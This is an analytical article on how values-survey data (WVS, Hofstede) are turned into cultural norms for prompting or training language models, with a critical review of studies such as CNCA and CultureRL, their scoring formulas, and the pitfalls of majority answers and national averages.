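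None of the four questions is about formality. A frightened employee may say nothing at all, and one who speaks freely may still use full titles. Germany and Britain both have a power-distance score of 35, but German speakers must choose between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, while English speakers have no equivalent choice. No survey of values would reveal this difference, though anyone who has learned German knows it.

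### From a value to a way of speaking

Even a perfect measure of respect for authority would help only if it predicted how people speak. The best-known theory of that link is the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who studied language use in several societies. In their account, the risk of causing offence with a request or a criticism is the sum of three things:

W = D + P + R

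D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is considered in that culture. As W rises, speakers tend to become more indirect or apologetic, and if W is high enough, they say nothing.

The theory gives a reason to expect that an employee will write more carefully to a manager where people accept large differences in power, because P is greater. But when the manager criticises the employee, the listener has less power than the speaker, so the same acceptance of hierarchy may make the message blunter. "People in this country are polite because they respect authority" would so be a misleading norm for an assistant that also writes on behalf of managers. Values surveys also contain little about the other two terms. They don't record how well an employee knows the manager, or whether colleagues regard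 a warning about a schedule as an affront or as part of the job.

A similar argument connects collectivism with indirectness. People who depend on a lasting group have more to lose from an open quarrel, so they have more reason to hint. However, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites work by Gudykunst and colleagues from 1996 and Park and colleagues from 2012 as evidence that individual characteristics sometimes predict communication preferences better than country does. It gives no effect sizes, so the size of the advantage is unclear. If the finding holds generally, a developer would learn more from a few of the user's emails than from the user's nationality.

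Atif and colleagues based about 1,200 simulated people on WVS respondents and gave each a high, medium or low position on the two axes of the cultural map. They then assigned communication styles at random, because they didn't think a person's values or region determined how the person argues. Each style combined high or low persuasiveness with high or low openness to other views. Three language models played these people in about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as remote work and the retirement age.

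Atif and colleagues found that about half of the people the models simulated failed from the start to show their assigned value profile, while between 2 and 7 per cent drifted away from it later. A persuasive style was strongly correlated with these failures. Removing the demographic details from the prompt helped some models, so a shorter prompt might work better, but the overall pattern remained. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will apply a WVS value in conversation just because the prompt contains it. The experiment also didn't test whether the value would affect the model's manners.

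People's general values also only weakly predict what they put first in a particular case. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset built with more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a 21-question form that measures Schwartz's ten values. They also chose concrete situations from subjects such as family and work. For each situation, they selected and ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer.

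The researchers then checked whether each participant's form ranked pairs of values in the same order as the participant had in the situation. For example, someone whose form ranks conformity above self-direction should also rank conformity higher when both values are at stake. The form predicted the order correctly for about 53 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated participants' chosen values into Schwartz's categories, and its mistakes would pull the result towards chance. Yao and colleagues had also selected situations in which several priorities were reasonable, which makes prediction hard. Even so, predictions that are right 53 per cent of the time are of very little use to a developer.

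Participants' priorities changed with the subject. On average across the four cultures, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but much less in personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). A general statement that people in a country value conformity would therefore be roughly right for law, rights and social justice but badly wrong for personal life choices.

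Values fit the answers better when participants ranked them for the specific situation. A language model acting as judge found that answers agreed with the chosen values in 95.3 per cent of cases. This test was lenient, because the judge still found agreement in 84.5 per cent of cases after the researchers swapped the top two values. The share of answers that clearly followed the participant's order of priority is more informative, and it fell from 34.9 to 12.5 per cent after the swap. Values therefore probably do influence what people say, but people weigh them afresh in each situation, and a general question can't record the result.

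### A person's own values and what they think others expect

Private values and shared expectations can differ, as in an office where everyone softens their criticism even though they would all welcome blunt criticism themselves. The mismatch can last because each person sees colleagues being tactful and concludes that they prefer tact. Expectations can also lag behind private values because people take time to notice that others have changed their minds.

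Re3Culture lets researchers compare personal views with perceived community norms, because participants reported both. They said what they themselves considered important or appropriate, and what they believed their cultural community broadly recognises or expects today, even where they disagreed. For the community answers, they were instructed to rely on current observation instead of stereotypes. Because the same people gave both sets of answers, differences in who took part can't explain a gap between them.

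Yao and colleagues report that the two sets of profiles "resemble but differ from one another". In their main text, they show the gap only in a chart, without a number, so it is unclear there whether the gap would often reverse a norm or merely weaken it. On their measure of distance between value profiles, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average and whole cultures by 0.354. A Singaporean's age or ethnic group may therefore matter almost as much as being Singaporean, which is another reason to be careful with norms for entire countries.

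When the researchers had language models simulate members of a culture, the models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own values in nearly all of the cultures. This partly supports using country prompts, since a conversational norm is a shared expectation. Adding WVS answers, which record personal values, could even move a model away from the expectations it should follow. But both models and participants may be drawing on the same well-known picture of a culture. Yao and colleagues warn that people's accounts of their community can reproduce stereotypes, so a model that matches those accounts may still be wrong about how people respond to a message.

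The obvious remedy is to ask people directly about expectations, which Re3Culture also does. Its participants chose a subject and completed sentences such as "people are encouraged to", "people should avoid" and "people usually do A rather than B". They produced more than 20,000 such principles for their community and for themselves. The GSEN survey also asks about norms instead of values, but its respondents rate how appropriate they themselves find an act.

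Re3Culture, however, also lacks data the developer needs, because Yao and colleagues discarded questions in which the decision was already fixed and only its expression or implementation remained. The employee who has decided to warn the manager and is looking for the right words has this kind of question. Other researchers have come closer to providing the needed data by asking people in several countries to rate actual conversational replies.

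The table sets out how far the nearest survey items are from a usable norm.

| Value | Nearest survey item | What it measures | What a conversational norm would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for authority | World Values Survey: whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Opinion on a change in society, compared with the present | Which superiors it applies to, how much deference they expect now, and which words show it |
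| Respect for authority | World Values Survey: obedience and good manners among up to five qualities for children | Priorities in bringing up children | Whether the same expectation applies to adults at work, and what counts as rude there |
| Respect for authority | Hofstede: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss | What respondents have seen of other people's behaviour | How people phrase an objection when they do make one |
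| Group harmony | None in the wave 7 core; Asian Barometer: avoiding open quarrels in a group | Agreement with a general rule, in Asia only | Who may disagree with whom, in private or in front of others, and how directly |
| Group harmony | Pew Research Center: harmony or the right to speak one's opinion | Which of the two matters more in public life | How people balance candour and tact in a private message |
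| Formality | None in the wave 7 core; Hofstede's power distance as a proxy | Relations between bosses and subordinates | Titles, pronouns, greetings and closings for each relationship, and when people drop them |

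## How are survey answers turned into written norms and put in a prompt?

Conversational norms have to be written from the survey items in the table above, because none of the items is itself a rule for how to talk. In two detailed studies of the method, language models did most of this writing. One team put the norms in the prompt, while the other used them to train a model that could then work without them in the prompt.

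### From survey answers to a norm prompt

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) took the first route in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, with a method called Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment (CNCA). They define cultural norms broadly, as shared beliefs or values and the behaviour that supports them, so many of the statements they call norms describe values.

Their survey data came from *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), in which Xu, Leng and colleagues prepared about 260 multiple-choice questions from the seventh wave of the WVS, grouped into 13 topics such as security, migration and religious values. For each country, they recorded the majority answer, meaning the most common one, even if fewer than half of respondents chose it. The 18 countries range from the United States and Germany to Thailand and Zimbabwe. They include the Netherlands but not Indonesia, so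 the data doesn't cover the Indonesian employee's country.

CNCA turns these answers into a prompt in four steps:

1. The researchers pick five questions from each topic, 65 in all, and keep the remaining 196 for testing.
2. They show a model one of the five questions with a country's answer, and the model writes a low-level norm, a sentence or so about what people there believe or expect.
3. The model condenses the five low-level norms into a high-level norm for the topic.
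4. When the researchers test a model on a new question, they add the low-level and high-level norms for that question's topic to the prompt.

In step 2, one version gave the model only the majority survey answer, and another gave it all the answer options, ranked from most to least popular. A third version left out the survey data and gave the model only the topic and the country's name, so it had to write the norms from what it had learned in training.

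In one published example, the model turned majority answers about religion in the United States into norms. It wrote that most Americans believe in life after death, that belief in heaven is widespread, and that many people, "influenced by predominant Christian values", believe in hell "as a place of damnation for the wicked". Its high-level norm was that Americans' core religious beliefs strongly influence their values. None of these norms describes how to behave. The survey question on hell covers only whether the respondent believes in it. The model added the Christian influence, the description of hell and the effect on people's values. These additions are plausible, but the prompt doesn't distinguish them from the survey's findings.

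In the final prompt, the researchers tell the model that it is a real person with, for example, a Dutch cultural background, and ask it to fill in the World Values Survey honestly. They give it the question, the options and the norms, tell it that it can refer to the norms, and ask for only the number of one option. The baseline was a country prompt, which was the same prompt without the norms. This made the test fair, because the norms had to improve on the country's name alone. But the prompt asks for role-play, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction worked better with three of their four models. With a better country prompt, the norms might have added less.

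### The alignment score

Wang and colleagues measured the result with a formula that Xu and colleagues had also used:

alignment score = 100 × (1 − √[(a₁ − r₁)² + (a₂ − r₂)² + … + (a_N − r_N)²] / D)

Each a is the number assigned to the country's majority answer to a question, each r is the number assigned to the model's answer, and D is the largest possible distance. A model that gives the majority answer to all N questions scores 100.

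Suppose a country's majority answers to four questions are 1, 2, 1 and 3, and the model answers 1, 3, 1 and 1, all on four-point scales. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 5, so the distance is √5, or about 2.24. Answers on a four-point scale can differ by at most 3, so the largest possible distance is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. The score is 100 × (1 − 2.24/6), or about 62.7. This is not the percentage of correct answers, since the model gave the majority answer to only half the questions.

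The formula also rewards answers near the middle of the scale. If majority answers fell evenly across a four-point scale, a model that always picked the second option would score about 59, while one that picked at random would score about 47. A model may therefore score in the sixties with little knowledge of a country. Long scales count for more than short ones, because the squared error can reach 81 on a ten-point question but only 9 on a four-point one. The formula treats option numbers as quantities even when the options have no order, as when respondents choose the most important of several national goals.

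### What the norms added

The researchers tested three small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese model, meaning they were trained on its output. Each score is an average over 18 countries and three runs.

| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
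| Country prompt | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Country prompt with pasted-in survey answers | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Norm prompt, from the topic only | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
| Norm prompt, from majority answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norm prompt, from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 61.87 | 64.91 | 65.99 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 62.48 | 61.28 | 66.20 |

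Norms from majority answers worked best for the two larger models, raising the 14B model's score by 2.69 points and the 8B model's by 1.67. Both gains were statistically significant. The 7B model gained only 0.44 points and did better with either kind of fine-tuning (further training on examples). Even the largest gain is modest. If every question had a four-point scale, the 14B model's typical error would have fallen from 1.03 options to 0.95.

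In the other rows, norms written without any survey data raised the 14B model's score by 0.85, about a third of the full gain, so part of the benefit came from having a model write out what it had already learned. Pasting in the survey questions and answers unchanged raised the score by 1.66, and rewriting the answers as norms added about one more point. The rewriting mattered more for the two smaller models, which did worse with raw answers than with the country's name alone.

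Such averages can hide large differences between countries. Xu and colleagues also tested a technique from *Self-Alignment* (2024). For each test question, they found the five most similar survey questions on the same topic and added the country's answers to the prompt. With Llama 3 8B, the average score rose from 66.22 to 67.33. Bolivia gained 8.4 points and Thailand 7.2, but the United States and Australia each lost more than 5, and in all, six of the 18 countries scored lower. A developer should therefore check the effect for each country before adding survey data for all of them.

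Xu and colleagues got an equally large gain without survey data by asking the model to consider how the country's culture relates to others, which raised its average score to 67.50. This suggests that a better-worded country prompt could have produced some of the gain from CNCA's norms.

Ranked answers did worse than majority answers for all three models, even though they contain more information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra options acted as noise. The scoring must also have contributed, because it compares the model's answer only with the majority answer. Information about the runner-up could hardly help and might well distract the model. These scores don't show whether the majority answer is the right target. Adding more norms steadily improved scores with majority answers but had erratic effects with ranked ones.

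Wang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning ability write better norms and make better use of them. The first claim has some support, since the 7B model improved with the larger models' norms, while the 14B model fell from 68.24 to 67.23 with the 7B model's norms. The second claim is doubtful. The three models differ in size and origin as well as reasoning, and the weakest was built on a model specialized for mathematics. An ordinary 14B Qwen model without reasoning training rose from 66.56 to 68.86 with the same norms. This was a smaller gain than the reasoning model's but the highest score in the study, so using norm prompts evidently doesn't require a reasoning model.

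These models are all small and old by current standards. The gain grew with model size in this study, but stronger models also tend to start with more knowledge about countries, so it is hard to say whether the best models of late 2026 would gain more or less.

### Training a model to follow the norms

The second team, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), used survey-derived norms in *CultureRL* as a standard for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They first selected WVS questions whose dominant answer differed clearly between countries, then kept the 62 that GPT-4o judged to concern a core cultural theme, such as gender roles or family obligations.

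Each survey question was shortened to a concept. For example, a question on whether work should always come first became "Work prioritization over leisure". A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the concepts by similarity of meaning into eight groups, including religion, gender roles and work ethics. For each country, the concept was combined with the dominant answer to make a value statement, for example that a Turkish respondent agrees that work should always come first.

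They trained Qwen2.5 3B, an even smaller model than those in the CNCA study, for nine countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. For each country, they used 500 questions that a language model had generated from WVS questions, following the method of *CultureLLM* (2024). They discarded any question too far in meaning from all eight groups. For the rest, they found the closest group and took the country's value statements from it. The model wrote several answers, and GPT-4o-mini compared each with those statements:

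- An answer that supports at least one statement earns +1.
- An answer that contradicts any statement earns −1, even if it supports others.
- An unrelated or evasive answer earns 0.

The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If four answers to the same question receive +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, so both the neutral answer (0) and the contradictory one (−1) become less likely.

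Zhao and colleagues trained one model for each of nine countries and a joint model for all nine. They compared these models with a prompting baseline and with ordinary fine-tuning. The prompting baseline adds similar WVS value statements to the prompt, as in *Self-Alignment*, while ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers. The table gives averages over the nine countries.

| Method | Similarity to WVS answers | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Content moderation |
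|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Prompting baseline | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, joint model | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, joint model | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

The first measure compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the country's, and a score of 100 means the two are identical. It is unrelated to CNCA's alignment score, so CultureRL's higher numbers are not evidence that it works better.

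On the WVS measure, the prompting baseline gained 2.6 points and the joint CultureRL model gained 10.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same countries gained 7.0, so most of the joint model's gain didn't depend on the reward. The separate models gained 15.6 points for Iraq but only 2.4 for the United States, which fits the idea that survey data help most where a model's default is furthest off.

How the norms were grouped had a similar effect. For Iraq, the result was 86.4 when the researchers scored answers against one group of the country's statements, 82.8 when they used all the statements, and 72.3 when they used the five closest to each question. For the United States, the three results were within a point of each other. The researchers tested this only for rewards, but a developer who plans to retrieve a few similar norms for each prompt should at least compare that with supplying all the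 norms on a topic.

### What training adds and what it costs

Training norms into a model saves space in the prompt, and it can help a small model that follows long instructions badly. It is less clear whether training works better than putting the norms in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried to train the norms into their 14B model. They gave the model low-level norms while it wrote out its reasoning about survey questions, kept the reasoning that led to the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on it without the norms. In a further round, they trained it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The score rose to 66.90, a gain half as large as the one from putting the norms in the prompt.

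Training may help partly by teaching a model to make better use of what it already knows about countries. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to WVS-style questions, choosing answers that changed when the prompt named a country. The training data included no country's survey answers, yet the average score rose by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

Training takes a moderate amount of computing. Zhao and colleagues used two high-end graphics processors and needed another model to judge every training answer. Training also requires access to the model's internal parameters or, for a closed model, a provider that offers fine-tuning. Norms in a prompt are easier to read and correct. If wave 8 shows that opinion in a country has shifted, a developer can edit a sentence in the prompt instead of training the model again.

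Errors in the reward are harder to find afterwards. Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against human labels for 101 answers, and it agreed in 81 per cent of cases, so roughly one reward in five was wrong. All the answers were scored on Chinese norms, so the check does not show whether the judge does better or worse on Iraqi or Bangladeshi norms.

The training also made the model's answers shorter and more decisive than those of the fine-tuned model, although the value statements contain nothing about style. When asked whether work is the main part of life, the Turkish version pointed to the strong emphasis on hard work in Turkey, while the fine-tuned model replied that views vary from person to person. The reward scheme could explain this difference, since it discourages neutral answers. If so, the training would make the model more direct for any country, including one where people expect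 a careful, qualified reply.

Training towards one set of values can also make other values harder to bring out. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, each towards one side of a cultural dimension, such as individualism rather than collectivism. The copies soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to. This was usually because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the other side, and much less often because they refused. The decline appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Training the models to recognise both sides restored much of the lost ability.

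The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models get far more varied training. The experiment is most relevant to CultureRL's single-country models. A company that trained an assistant on Indonesian norms might find it less able to help an Indonesian employee write to a Dutch manager. The joint model may avoid this problem because it is trained on different countries' norms, which conflict with one another, but this needs testing.

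### From percentages to a rule for addressing a manager

The question about greater respect for authority shows how much a model has to add to turn an answer into a rule. Australia and Japan make a good pair because their answers differ sharply. The percentages below are unweighted, come from the World Values Survey files for the two countries, and cover only people who gave an answer. The norms and rules illustrate what a model could write if it followed CNCA's steps and then advised an employee.

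| Step | Australia | Japan | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Good 58, don't mind 30, bad 11 | Good 2, don't mind 17, bad 81 | Survey data |
| Majority answer | A good thing | A bad thing | Survey data |
| Low-level norm | "Most Australians would welcome greater respect for authority." | "Most Japanese people would regard greater respect for authority as a bad thing." | Survey data, reworded |
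| High-level norm | "Australians believe people should defer to those in authority." | "Japanese people are sceptical of authority." | Mostly the model |
| Rule for addressing a manager | "Use a formal title and raise doubts deferentially." | "Speak as an equal and state doubts plainly." | The model alone |

The rules are close to the opposite of ordinary practice. Australian employees commonly call their managers by their first names, while Japanese employees typically use a surname with a title or *-san* and choose more polite verb forms for superiors. No single step looks absurd, though. The low-level norms match the survey answers. The high-level norms turn an opinion about a change in society into a general attitude, and the rules base manners on that attitude, although values only weakly predict how people speak.

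The survey doesn't record respondents' reasons, which would help here. Japanese respondents may think there is already enough respect for authority, or they may have taken "authority" to mean the state. A World Values Survey summary of the Japanese results gives some support to the second reading, describing a tendency to expect the government to provide security but to dislike "authority". Neither reading indicates how to address a department head. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about social order. A model couldn't reliably infer this difference from their answers alone.

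A capable model might well recommend *-san* and polite verb forms despite the Japanese norm. The advice would be right, but the survey would have contributed nothing to it. A developer who saw only the finished message could easily credit the norm for advice that came from the model's training.

Japan is also unusual in that its answers produce a distinctive norm. In IHSN's figures for wave 5, 63 per cent of those who answered said "good", so many countries would probably receive the same low-level norm, as Australia and Malaysia would. In the World Values Survey file for Czechia, "good" led "don't mind" by only 15 people out of about 1,200, yet the norm would leave out those who said "don't mind".

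### Tests on the same survey

CNCA's main results come from questions that the researchers hadn't used to write the norms, so the model couldn't copy the answers. But the norms and the test questions came from the same survey and covered the same topics. For example, the published American norms cover belief in God, life after death, hell and heaven, and the survey's other questions on religion include how often people pray. Someone who knows that most Americans believe in heaven can make a better guess about how often they pray. The test therefore shows that some of a country's survey answers help a model predict others, which is useful for filling gaps in a survey, but it doesn't show that they help with conversational tasks such as writing to a manager.

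CultureRL is more circular because its norms came from the WVS, its training questions imitated WVS questions, its judge rewarded agreement with WVS statements, and its main test used WVS answers. Zhao and colleagues don't say in their main text whether that test excluded the 62 questions used to derive the norms. If the test included those questions, part of the gain may reflect direct training on the test answers.

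They also compared free-form answers, which are closer to what an assistant produces. They took 100 value-related questions from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o choose between answers from CultureRL and the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o chose CultureRL's answers more often for most countries. But they had given GPT-4o each country's full set of WVS value statements as a guide, so it was checking for much the same thing that the training had rewarded. Users may care about other qualities. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons PRISM's users gave for preferring an answer in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 per cent of comments, and agreement on values in 11.4 per cent.

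*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey comparisons altogether, arguing that this kind of approach "goes astray" as a test of cultural alignment whatever the scores. That seems too sweeping, because such a test can show that a model misjudges what most people in a country believe, which is a real fault. The objection is stronger for conversation, because CNCA's tests ask only for an option number, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* warns that results from single-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) may not carry over to longer text.

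### Tests outside the survey

Wang and colleagues ran one test without WVS questions, using *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). *CDEval* has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. Each question has two options, representing opposite sides of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. The test is only partly independent, because all three of CNCA's creators worked on it and its questions reflect GPT-4's idea of what the dimensions look like in daily life.

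In the CNCA study, the model played a person from China, Germany, the United States or Russia and earned a point whenever its choice matched the country's overall tendency on the cultural dimension being tested. The best CNCA model averaged 60.5 per cent, compared with 59.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 50 for random guessing. On power distance, the two methods were practically equal at 60.7. On the dimension that contrasts competition with cooperation and care, the best CNCA model scored only 37.6, well below chance. The scoring is crude, because even for a country that leans only slightly towards hierarchy, the model must choose the hierarchical option every time to get a perfect score. The study used this test only on models fine-tuned by the researchers, so it provides no evidence about norm prompts.

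CultureRL's training clearly moved the model's answers to Hofstede's own questionnaire closer to the countries' profiles, but the answers still did not resemble those profiles. The average distance from Hofstede's published country scores fell from 246 for the untrained model to 118 for the joint model. A distance of 118 across six dimensions means a typical error of about 48 points on each, and the scores for these countries run from about 0 to 100. Guessing 50 for every dimension would give a distance of at most 122 for any country with scores in that range, and the joint model's distance was greater than 122 for five of the nine countries. Part of the error may come from the arbitrary constants in Hofstede's formulas, which shift all of a model's scores up or down.

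The content-moderation test comes closest to language use. Models read posts in nine languages, one for each country, and label them as offensive, hateful or biased. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The test is only weakly related to a values survey. The core WVS questionnaire doesn't ask about attitudes towards offensive language in public and private life, although *CultureLLM* justifies the test by suggesting that the survey may reveal them. Language is also a rough stand-in for country. The Arabic posts represent Iraq in CultureRL, while *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) assigns similar Arabic test sets to the whole Middle East.

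CultureRL raised the average from 41.2 to about 48, whereas ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. China accounted for over 40 per cent of the joint model's improvement, while the model's result for Bangladesh fell slightly. Since the survey contains so little about offensive speech, the improvement may come partly from a side effect of training, such as the model giving a definite answer more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training refined knowledge the model already had.

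The prompting baseline did worse than the untrained model on this test in all nine countries, with the average falling from 41.2 to 31.6, even though the same survey material had improved the model's WVS answers. Zhao and colleagues think the value statements distracted the model from judging whether a post was harmful. A larger model might ignore irrelevant statements more easily than one with three billion parameters. Still, a developer who adds survey norms to every prompt should check how the assistant does on other tasks, and should probably leave the norms out when they are irrelevant to the task.

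## Is the majority answer the right thing to put in the prompt?

CNCA's norms worked best with majority answers, but CNCA also scored the models against those answers, so its test couldn't show whether majority answers belong in a prompt.

Suppose that 51 per cent of people in one country and 95 per cent in another agree that employees should never contradict a manager in front of others. Using the majority answer would produce the same norm for both countries: "People in this country believe that employees should never contradict a manager in front of others." An assistant that applied this norm to everybody would misjudge 49 people in every 100 in the first country and 5 in the second. With a margin of error of about 2.8 points, a repeat of the survey in the first country could easily find a majority for the opposite view.

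Real answers cause the same problem. The question about greater respect for authority would produce the same norm for Cyprus, where 44 per cent said "good", as for Egypt, where 76 per cent did. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compared language models with WVS respondents from 14 countries on 31 questions. The most common answer accounted for 49.98 per cent of people's responses, so norms built from such answers would leave out about half of what people said.

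### How much people in one country differ

Most of the variation in the answers from Cyprus and Egypt is within each country, even though the two countries are 32 points apart. If "good" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, and the two countries have equal weight, the overall share answering "good" is 60 per cent and the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Each country's share is 0.16 away from the overall share, so the variance between the countries is 0.16², or 0.0256, which is about 11 per cent of the total. The other 89 per cent is disagreement among Cypriots and among Egyptians. For Australia and Japan, which are 56 points apart on this question, the variance between countries is still only 37 per cent of the total.

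Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found much the same thing on a larger scale in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, which examined three datasets, including WVS answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Differences in how people use rating scales did not explain the results.

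They found one exception, conformity values, which showed a pattern that could make them a good measure of culture as something people share. Because conformity includes politeness, national averages may be more informative about manners than about most other subjects, though the averages still don't record how anyone speaks.

People in the same country also differ in what they think a value such as freedom or creativity means in practice. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports that, in most cases, the examples people gave of a value varied more within countries than between them. People could also match most examples from another country to the right value.

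The amount of disagreement within a country also changes over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* measured how far individuals' ratings were from their country's average and found no general trend. Disagreement seemed to grow in some countries and shrink in others, so a developer can't apply one standard correction to every country's norms.

People in a country may disagree about values and still agree about manners. Two Germans with opposite views on authority will both address an unfamiliar official as *Sie*. If people share a norm, a prompt can state it without a percentage. But deriving a norm from survey answers turns personal values, on which people do disagree, into what looks like a shared rule.

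### Inferring a person's values from a national average

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. Parts of the United States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle where literacy was already high.

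An assistant makes a mistake if it treats an Indonesian employee as deferential because Indonesia has a high power-distance score. The score may not describe a trait that individuals have. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues point out that Hofstede identified four value dimensions by comparing countries but found no matching dimensions among individuals. Survey answers can be correlated across national averages without being correlated across individuals.

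Associations found between countries sometimes also hold among individuals within them. *Cultural values* compared the two dimensions of the cultural map with people's ratings of their own health, and found that each dimension was related to health in a similar way within countries and between them. But showing this required data on individuals, and cultural values explained only 4 to 17 per cent of the variation in health within each country.

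### Why alignment scores favour the majority answer

A model scored on how often it matches individual respondents can do better by ignoring disagreement within a country than by representing it accurately. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's respondents choose A and 40 per cent choose B. A model that always answers A will match a randomly chosen respondent 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers A in 60 per cent of cases and B in the rest reproduces the country's split exactly, but it will match only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

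Zhang and colleagues found this effect when they fine-tuned six small models on WVS answers. They trained each model on 20 people per country, chosen for the variety of their answers. They asked the models to play other respondents, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Alignment rose for all six models, but their answers became far less varied. The table gives the range across the models.

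| | People | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between answers from different countries (0–100) | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human answer | 50.0% | 38.5–41.6% | 45.8–57.7% |
| Average number of options used | 3.61 | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.71 |

The models didn't always give the majority answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe choice because it is close to most of the others. But "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on their own measure, at about 0.79 compared with 0.74, so the explanation is incomplete. Alignment also fell more for some people than for others, and for one Nigerian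 persona it fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen models.

This experiment was about training, and a prompt may have a weaker effect. But a prompt that contains only majority answers has less variety than the training data did.

Other measures compare whole distributions. In *WorldValuesBench*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) grouped WVS respondents by continent, education, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, then measured how far models' answers were from each group's. Two small models did about as well as a baseline that always gave the group's most common answer, and worse than one that spread its answers evenly over the scale. The majority answer apparently described a group no better than a uniform guess did.

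A simple remedy is to record the share of people who hold a view. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) represents each country by the weighted share of respondents who take the affirmative side on each topic. This distinguishes a country at 51 per cent from one at 95 per cent, but it still treats mild and strong agreement as the same.

### Personas that carry the spread

Another approach is to give the model many individuals instead of one national statement. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, did this in four steps:

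1. They sampled real WVS respondents from a country and took their answers to the ten items behind the cultural map.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description, starting with "You", for every possible answer to each item. One person's ten descriptions make up a persona.
3. They gave a model the persona and a different WVS question, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.
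4. They averaged these probabilities over all the country's personas.

Because the personas come from a sample of real people, a combination of values common in Ghana will also be common among the Ghanaian personas. The researchers tested 12 models on 35 questions. They chose nine countries and territories at the edges of the cultural map, such as Japan, Sweden, Jordan and Ghana, and added the United Kingdom.

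The value personas predicted national averages better than a country prompt did in most combinations of model and country. They also beat personas that contained only facts such as age and education. The largest gains were for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding the country's name to the personas made only a modest difference. Most of the gain came from the first few personas, so a developer wouldn't need thousands of them.

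The researchers told the model that wrote the descriptions to prevent unwarranted inferences. For example, a description of someone who opposes homosexuality should not imply that the person is conservative in general. Descriptions written without this instruction gave worse predictions. The same instruction is useful for norm prompts, since a norm about respect for authority could easily lead a model to assume other traditional attitudes.

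Even with personas, the models' answers varied less than people's. The usual way to increase variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the options. This has a side effect, because it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for that with this formula:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The analyst chooses β so that the average answer stays the same. In this invented example, T is 2 and the percentages are rounded.

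| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 5% | 85% | 8% | 2% | 2.07 |
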